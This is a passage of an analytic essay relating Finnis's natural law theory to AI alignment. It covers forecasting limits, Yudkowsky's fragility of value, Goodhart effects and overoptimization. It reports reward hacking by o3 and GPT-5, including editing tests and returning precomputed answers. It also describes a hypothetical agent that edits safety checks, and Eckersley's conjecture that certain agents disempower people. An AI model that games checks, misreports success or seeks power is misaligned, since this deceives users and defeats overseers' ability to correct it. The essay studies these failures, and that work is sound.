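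The Cup's questions are about the near future. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that there are about fifty in a season, and mentions elections in Nepal and a possible American attack on Iran. Metaculus (2026) lists the autumn season as running from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, with new questions every week, so most of them must be answerable within weeks or a few months. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament for bots concerned events between January and May 2026. Results like these are good evidence that AI could help the charity estimate the chance of a flood this winter. They are much weaker evidence that it could estimate how bed nets will affect the population in 2126, and nobody can check such a forecast in time to learn from it.

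To choose between acts, the charity also needs to forecast what will happen if it distributes the nets and what will happen if it doesn't. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the open challenges for AI. They are hard to score because the charity will do only one of the two, so nobody will observe the results of the other.

DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where newly discovered considerations have often overturned earlier conclusions, to see which methods perform best as such discoveries become more frequent. Such tests would at least show how quickly forecasting skill declines as conditions become less familiar. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian translation of an article from *The Economist*, raises the question of whether there are limits to prediction that neither people nor AI can pass.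 Lenman's births are plausibly beyond any such limits, since they depend on differences of seconds in strangers' lives.

Even perfect forecasts would solve only one of the two problems. With them, the charity could decide whether to build the clinic or the flood wall. A city council could also learn how many people a hospice would comfort and how many evenings of music a concert hall would provide, but on Finnis's view it could not work out from those forecasts which to build.

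## Goodhart effects and the fragility of value

A council that cannot tell whether a hospice or a concert hall would do more good could still write a scoring rule and have a machine maximize it, but the rule might leave something out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a single omission could ruin the future if the machine were powerful enough.

### Leaving out one value

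Yudkowsky thinks the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail, along with the standards people use to revise those values. He imagines three minds that each have nearly all the values people have:

- A mind that lacks boredom finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that wants enjoyable feelings, but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either.
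- A mind that places no value on conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits he isn't sure this is possible.)

A mind that cares only about feelings has in effect plugged itself into Nozick's experience machine, which Finnis also rejects. Yudkowsky says that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

Yudkowsky argues that intelligence would not lead such a machine to notice its mistake, because it would have only its own values to judge by. Human boredom is a product of evolution, and most possible utility maximizers would explore only as long as exploring was useful, then repeat the best thing they had found. He would welcome a future full of strange beings with pleasures he could not understand, but he thinks it will come about only if something that values variety steers towards it.

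One objection is that any capable agent would seek new information and an accurate picture of the world, because both help with almost any goal. This is true, but an agent with that motive would lose interest once it had learned everything useful. A better objection is that Yudkowsky assumes one agent will shape the whole future. Several agents with different goals, competing and bargaining, might produce a world with much more in it.

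His argument is also stronger when a value is missing than when values are weighted slightly differently. Someone who likes novelty less than most people still gets bored eventually, and it is hard to believe a future built to that person's taste would be worthless. Finnis's scholar and Maya the musician give different priority to knowledge and art, but neither thinks the other's good is worth nothing.

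### Whether language models change the argument

Language models learn from human writing, whereas in 2009 it was natural to imagine programmers writing down a machine's values and forgetting one. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, people are unaware of most of the values they rely on, but language models absorb them from text. The paper therefore argues that the *orthogonality thesis*, which says that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, does not apply to these models.

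The researcher Matthew Barnett made a similar argument in 2023, after GPT-4 proved able to judge everyday moral questions about as well as most people. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to act on them.

Both have a point. A developer can now ask a language model what an objective leaves out, and the answer will probably include values such as boredom. This makes careless omissions of the kind discussed in 2009 less likely. But a person can understand honesty and still deceive others, and a model that can describe a value may likewise have learned in training to pursue something else.

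### Four ways for a measure to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A *Goodhart effect* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone strongly optimizes it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Suppose a school wants its pupils to read more and gives a prize for borrowing library books.

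| Type | What goes wrong | At the school |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so the highest scores are partly luck | The top borrower may just live next door to the library |
| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones | A child who borrows 100 books a week can't be reading them all |
| Causal | The measure and the goal go together, but raising one does not raise the other | Sending every child home with ten books does not make them readers |
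| Adversarial | Someone games the measure | Children who want the prize borrow books and return them unopened |

*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional effects are the easiest to deal with, because anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount high scores accordingly. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate. The school could study ordinary borrowing for years without learning what happens at 100 books a week.

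### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a Goodhart effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and called its scores the "gold" scores. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labeled by the large one. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold scores changed.

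They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, has a language model write *n* answers and keeps the one that the imitation scores highest. With both methods, the gold score at first rose and later fell, while the imitation's own score kept rising. These formulas fitted the results:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

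*d* measures how far the answers have moved from what the original model would write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α determines the early gains and β the later losses.

For best-of-*n*, *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives these results.

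| Answers to choose from | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

A score of 0 is the average for the original model, so choosing among 24 million answers would be no better than taking the first one.

Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-*n* formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per request, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Using larger reward models and training them on more comparisons led to better gold scores. A larger language model did not over-optimize more than a smaller one. The models are obsolete, so the formula's constants are of little use for predicting how current systems behave.

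Ordinary noise does not explain the fall. If quality and random error are independent, each follows a bell curve and the average error is zero, then

expected quality = average + (score − average) × *V*(quality) / (*V*(quality) + *V*(error))

where *V* is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better than average. That is disappointing, but higher scores still go with better answers. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

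Rare but enormous errors can also cause Goodhart effects. Suppose a program scores letters accurately, except that it gives one letter in 1,000 a huge bonus for no reason. The highest-scoring of 10 letters has only a 1 percent chance of being one of these. The highest-scoring of 10,000 is almost certainly one, so it will be no better on average than a letter picked at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result depends on how common very large errors are. They call the effect *weak* if optimizing hard ends up useless, as with the letters, and *strong* if it ends up harmful, as it would if the letters that got the bonus were also worse than average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a *benign* case, where extreme differences in real quality are more common than extreme errors and optimization remains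 useful.

### Reward hacking in recent models

The evaluation organization METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30 percent) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought the difference arose because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, but it instead found the answer that the scoring system had already calculated and returned that.

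METR also asked o3 ten times whether this kind of cheating matched the user's intentions, and its answer was no every time. This supports Yudkowsky's reply to Barnett, at least for this model, because the cheating evidently did not result from misunderstanding the user.

In *ImpossibleBench* (2026), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered programming tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by breaking the instructions, for instance by editing the tests. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time on one set of these tasks, a high rate partly because the tasks left no honest way to pass. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the figure is not an estimate of how often current systems cheat in ordinary use.

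In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine how similar behaviour could cause a disaster. A company tells a coding agent to reduce power cuts and to keep its software passing simulated safety tests. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the software still passes. The reported number of power cuts falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

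### Goods that the objective omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove two theorems about an objective that includes only some of the things a person cares about. In their model, the person always prefers more of each thing, each has a lowest possible level, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. The machine's objective, or *proxy*, also rises with each thing it includes.

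Their first theorem is that if the machine's optimization settles into a final state, everything the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible level. This is because, if an omitted thing were above that level, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources for something the proxy counts, and get a higher score.

The second theorem says when the loss has no limit. It requires, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction always leads to something impossible or bad. It also requires that at least one omitted thing can fall low enough. If both conditions hold, every proxy that omits something eventually makes the person worse off than any level one cares to name. One set of assumptions that guarantees the first condition is that

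- the benefit of a little more of each thing, relative to its cost in resources, never rises and shrinks towards zero as the amount grows
- the benefits of different things simply add up, and so do their costs
- the cost of a little more of anything never falls below some fixed positive amount.

For a small example of the first theorem, suppose an agent divides ten units of resources between a person's health, *h*, and knowledge, *k*, and that

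welfare = √*h* + √*k*

| Health | Knowledge | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

An even split is best. An agent that counts only health and starts from the top row will at first improve the person's welfare by accident, then continue past the even split until no knowledge is left. The loss is limited here because knowledge cannot fall below zero, so the second theorem does not apply.

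The example only partly supports Yudkowsky. Welfare of 3.16 is still 71 percent of the maximum, which is far from worthless. If the formula multiplied the two square roots instead of adding them, an even split would give 5 and the health-only plan would give 0. A single omission makes everything worthless only if the other goods lose their value without the missing one. That is plausible if the missing good is conscious experience, but less so if it is humour or play.

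Finnis would object to the calculation because it assumes a measure of overall good. The formula gives health and knowledge equal weight. If knowledge had a tenth of health's weight, the health-only plan would score 3.16 out of a possible 3.18, a loss of about half a percent. The 29 percent loss in the original example therefore depends on the weights, which Finnis thinks nobody could discover.

Finnis can still say, without a formula, that the agent drove a basic good to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem comes close to this description because it uses only the proxy and the limits on resources, not the person's utility. They say that the final state may not even be a bad one. Their second theorem is about how far utility falls, so Finnis could not use it.

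Finnis needs a further premise to call the final state bad, because the health-only plan provides more health than any other and so no other plan beats it on both goods. He can appeal to his requirement not to discount any basic good arbitrarily, which an agent that treats knowledge as worthless plainly violates. Koons and Shea can answer more simply that the last bit of health was not worth all of a person's knowledge.

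### Fixing on a result in advance

Finnis says that a narrow target replaces the overall good when people who claim to be maximizing good make the calculation seem workable by fixing on something they have "already set their hearts on". His examples include raising national wealth by collectivizing farms, ending a war, catching heretics and getting a president re-elected. People dwell on the benefits of the favoured result and the disadvantages of not getting it, and disregard fairness and their other commitments. The calculation then gives a definite answer, the most efficient way to get what they wanted. In the case of the farms, this was to force the farmers into collectives and kill those who resisted.

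This is a lot like optimizing a proxy. In both cases a definite target replaces something much broader, efficient methods are sought only for that target, and nothing protects what it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of recommendation systems that maximize clicks or viewing time because these are easy to measure and community well-being is not.

A company may choose clicks as a target for convenience and know that they are a poor substitute, whereas Finnis's planners have a passion for their target and mistake it for the result of a calculation. Finnis also thinks that people who chose a different focus could condemn the same policy "on consequentialist grounds", and that their calculation would be equally senseless. An AI researcher who talks about a proxy usually assumes that there is something definite for it to approximate.

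Finnis would also condemn the killing of the farmers even if the planners had left nothing out and measured everything correctly.

### Failing to write the function, or having none to write

One diagnosis of the health-only agent is that a correct function of health and knowledge exists, and the designer failed to write it down. Finnis's diagnosis is that no function is the correct one, although some are clearly bad.

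Marklund and colleagues adopt the first diagnosis. They assume that every outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1, and ask how much information a designer must provide for a highly capable agent to pursue a safe approximation of that reward. They focus on competence because a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it, whereas a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and does no harm.

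In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and

information needed ≥ *D* / *a*

where *a* is the chance that any particular outcome turns out to be achievable, and *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about, and so must identify many safe ones. Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, that the agent should reach a safe outcome at least half the time, and that *a* is one in a billion. Then *D* is about 4 bits, and the designer must provide at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes.

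That is far less than the text used to train a language model. Marklund and colleagues expect the true figure to be vastly larger, because describing even one outcome might take terabytes. But their theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this assumption within groups of similar outcomes, though not between groups. People generalize much more widely than that, and language models seem to as well, so the theorem probably doesn't show how hard the task would be in practice.

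Goodhart effects occur whether or not goods are commensurable. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold model was the correct function and gave every answer a single number, yet the gold score still fell. When o3 returned an answer it had not calculated, its users wanted a faster program and did not have to weigh speed against a different good, such as friendship. A scoring program can pick bad letters even if letters have only one kind of merit. Such failures are therefore no evidence that goods are incommensurable, and fixing all of them would not refute Finnis.

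The two diagnoses differ about what would remain after the designer put knowledge back into the objective. Take

score = √*h* + *w*√*k*

If *w* is 0.5, the best plan gives 8 units to health and 2 to knowledge. If *w* is 1, it gives 5 to each, and if *w* is 2, it gives 2 to health and 8 to knowledge. All three plans keep some of both goods. On the first diagnosis, at most one of the three weights is correct, and more research might reveal which. On Finnis's diagnosis, all three may be reasonable, and someone has to choose one, as a community chooses a speed limit.

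Natural law theory therefore offers a warning against treating even a full list of goods as a finished objective. It also gives designers a way to check, without assigning weights, whether a plan completely neglects any basic good. Under the theory, some limits should not be terms in the sum. Bao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the theory, since they want safety, legality and privacy to be hard constraints that no amount of helpfulness can offset.

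### Better proxies and weaker optimization

An engineer might reply that none of this requires a new theory of value, because developers can improve proxies that fail, revise them during use, or optimize for them less strongly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revising the proxy can work. In their model, the person watches the machine and regularly gives it a new proxy that includes whatever matters most at that point, relative to the resources it requires. If the machine doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough between revisions, each step is an improvement. If it can also hold constant everything the proxy omits, a suitable series of revisions leads to the best possible state. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a machine leave a large and unknown set of things alone.

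Their proof assumes that the person has a complete utility function, but revision would be useful even without one. Suppose a user thinks any *w* between 0.5 and 2 is reasonable. Once health has more than 8 of the ten units, giving the next unit to knowledge is better under every weight in that range. The user can then tell the agent to change course, and likewise if knowledge gets more than 8. Between these two points, the user may have no view about which plan is better. The agent would avoid both extremes without anyone having to choose an exchange rate.

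Gao and colleagues also calculate that training a new reward model at regular intervals should raise the final gold score. If a developer divides the same amount of reinforcement learning into *m* rounds, the score rises by β*d* log *m*, provided α and β stay the same from round to round.

Weaker optimization has some theoretical support too. Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent can do better than untrained behaviour by optimizing some proxy weakly enough, however little information the designer can provide. The only condition is that the best untrained policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. They call the result Goldilocks' law. Developers already limit optimization by stopping training early or by keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour, and they could also use a quantilizer. But a weaker optimizer also finds fewer good plans. Developers cannot work out from the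 theorem how much optimization is right, and outside an experiment they lack the gold score that would reveal it.

These methods may well be enough to prevent the failures described in this literature. They would not resolve Finnis's complaint about what "the greatest net good" means, but a developer who only wants a useful assistant that doesn't neglect anything important doesn't need to resolve it.

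### Uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a utility function in the strict sense. He starts from theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Many of these theorems, including several by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, show that attractive principles together produce a circular ranking, in which, for example, population A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

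| Population | People and their well-being |
|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 |
| B | 10 people at 101, and 1,000 at 1 |
| C | 1,010 people at 3 |

B seems at least as good as A, because the original ten are better off and the others have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it is equal and has a higher total and average. But A seems better than C, where everyone's life is barely worth living. No complete and consistent ranking can respect all three judgments.

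Eckersley thinks similar conflicts will arise between freedom, knowledge, fairness and other goods. He proposes that a system be uncertain in such cases and considers two ways to arrange this.

One approach is to let the system treat some options as incomparable. He proves that at least two of the judgments in a circle must then become uncertain. If the system firmly accepted that B is at least as good as A and that C is better than B, it would have to rank C above A by transitivity, which contradicts the remaining judgment outright.

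The other option is to give the system probabilities for different complete rankings. Every complete ranking contradicts at least one of the *n* judgments in the circle, so the system must give at least one judgment a probability of 1/*n* or more of being wrong. With three populations, that probability is at least one third.

Finnis could accept the proposal about incomparable options more easily than the one about probabilities. Eckersley says the former suits people who feel torn between objectives they cannot trade off. The proposal about probabilities is compatible with a single correct ranking that nobody knows. If a designer used the probabilities to calculate an average score for each option, the system would again have one number to maximize. Eckersley suggests other rules, such as taking the option most likely to be best if it leads by a clear margin, and otherwise asking a human.

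A system that finds two options incomparable still has to do something. Eckersley lists possibilities including waiting, asking for supervision, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, and he admits that none is ideal. Waiting can be the worst choice in an emergency, when a patient may die before anyone answers.

He ends with two conjectures. The first is that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower other people, who might get in their way. The second is that powerful agents that are uncertain of their objectives will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. This exception could cover many cases. An agent that is unsure whether people most need health, knowledge or friendship might conclude that money and computing power would help with all three, and that anyone who tries to take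 these away threatens all three.
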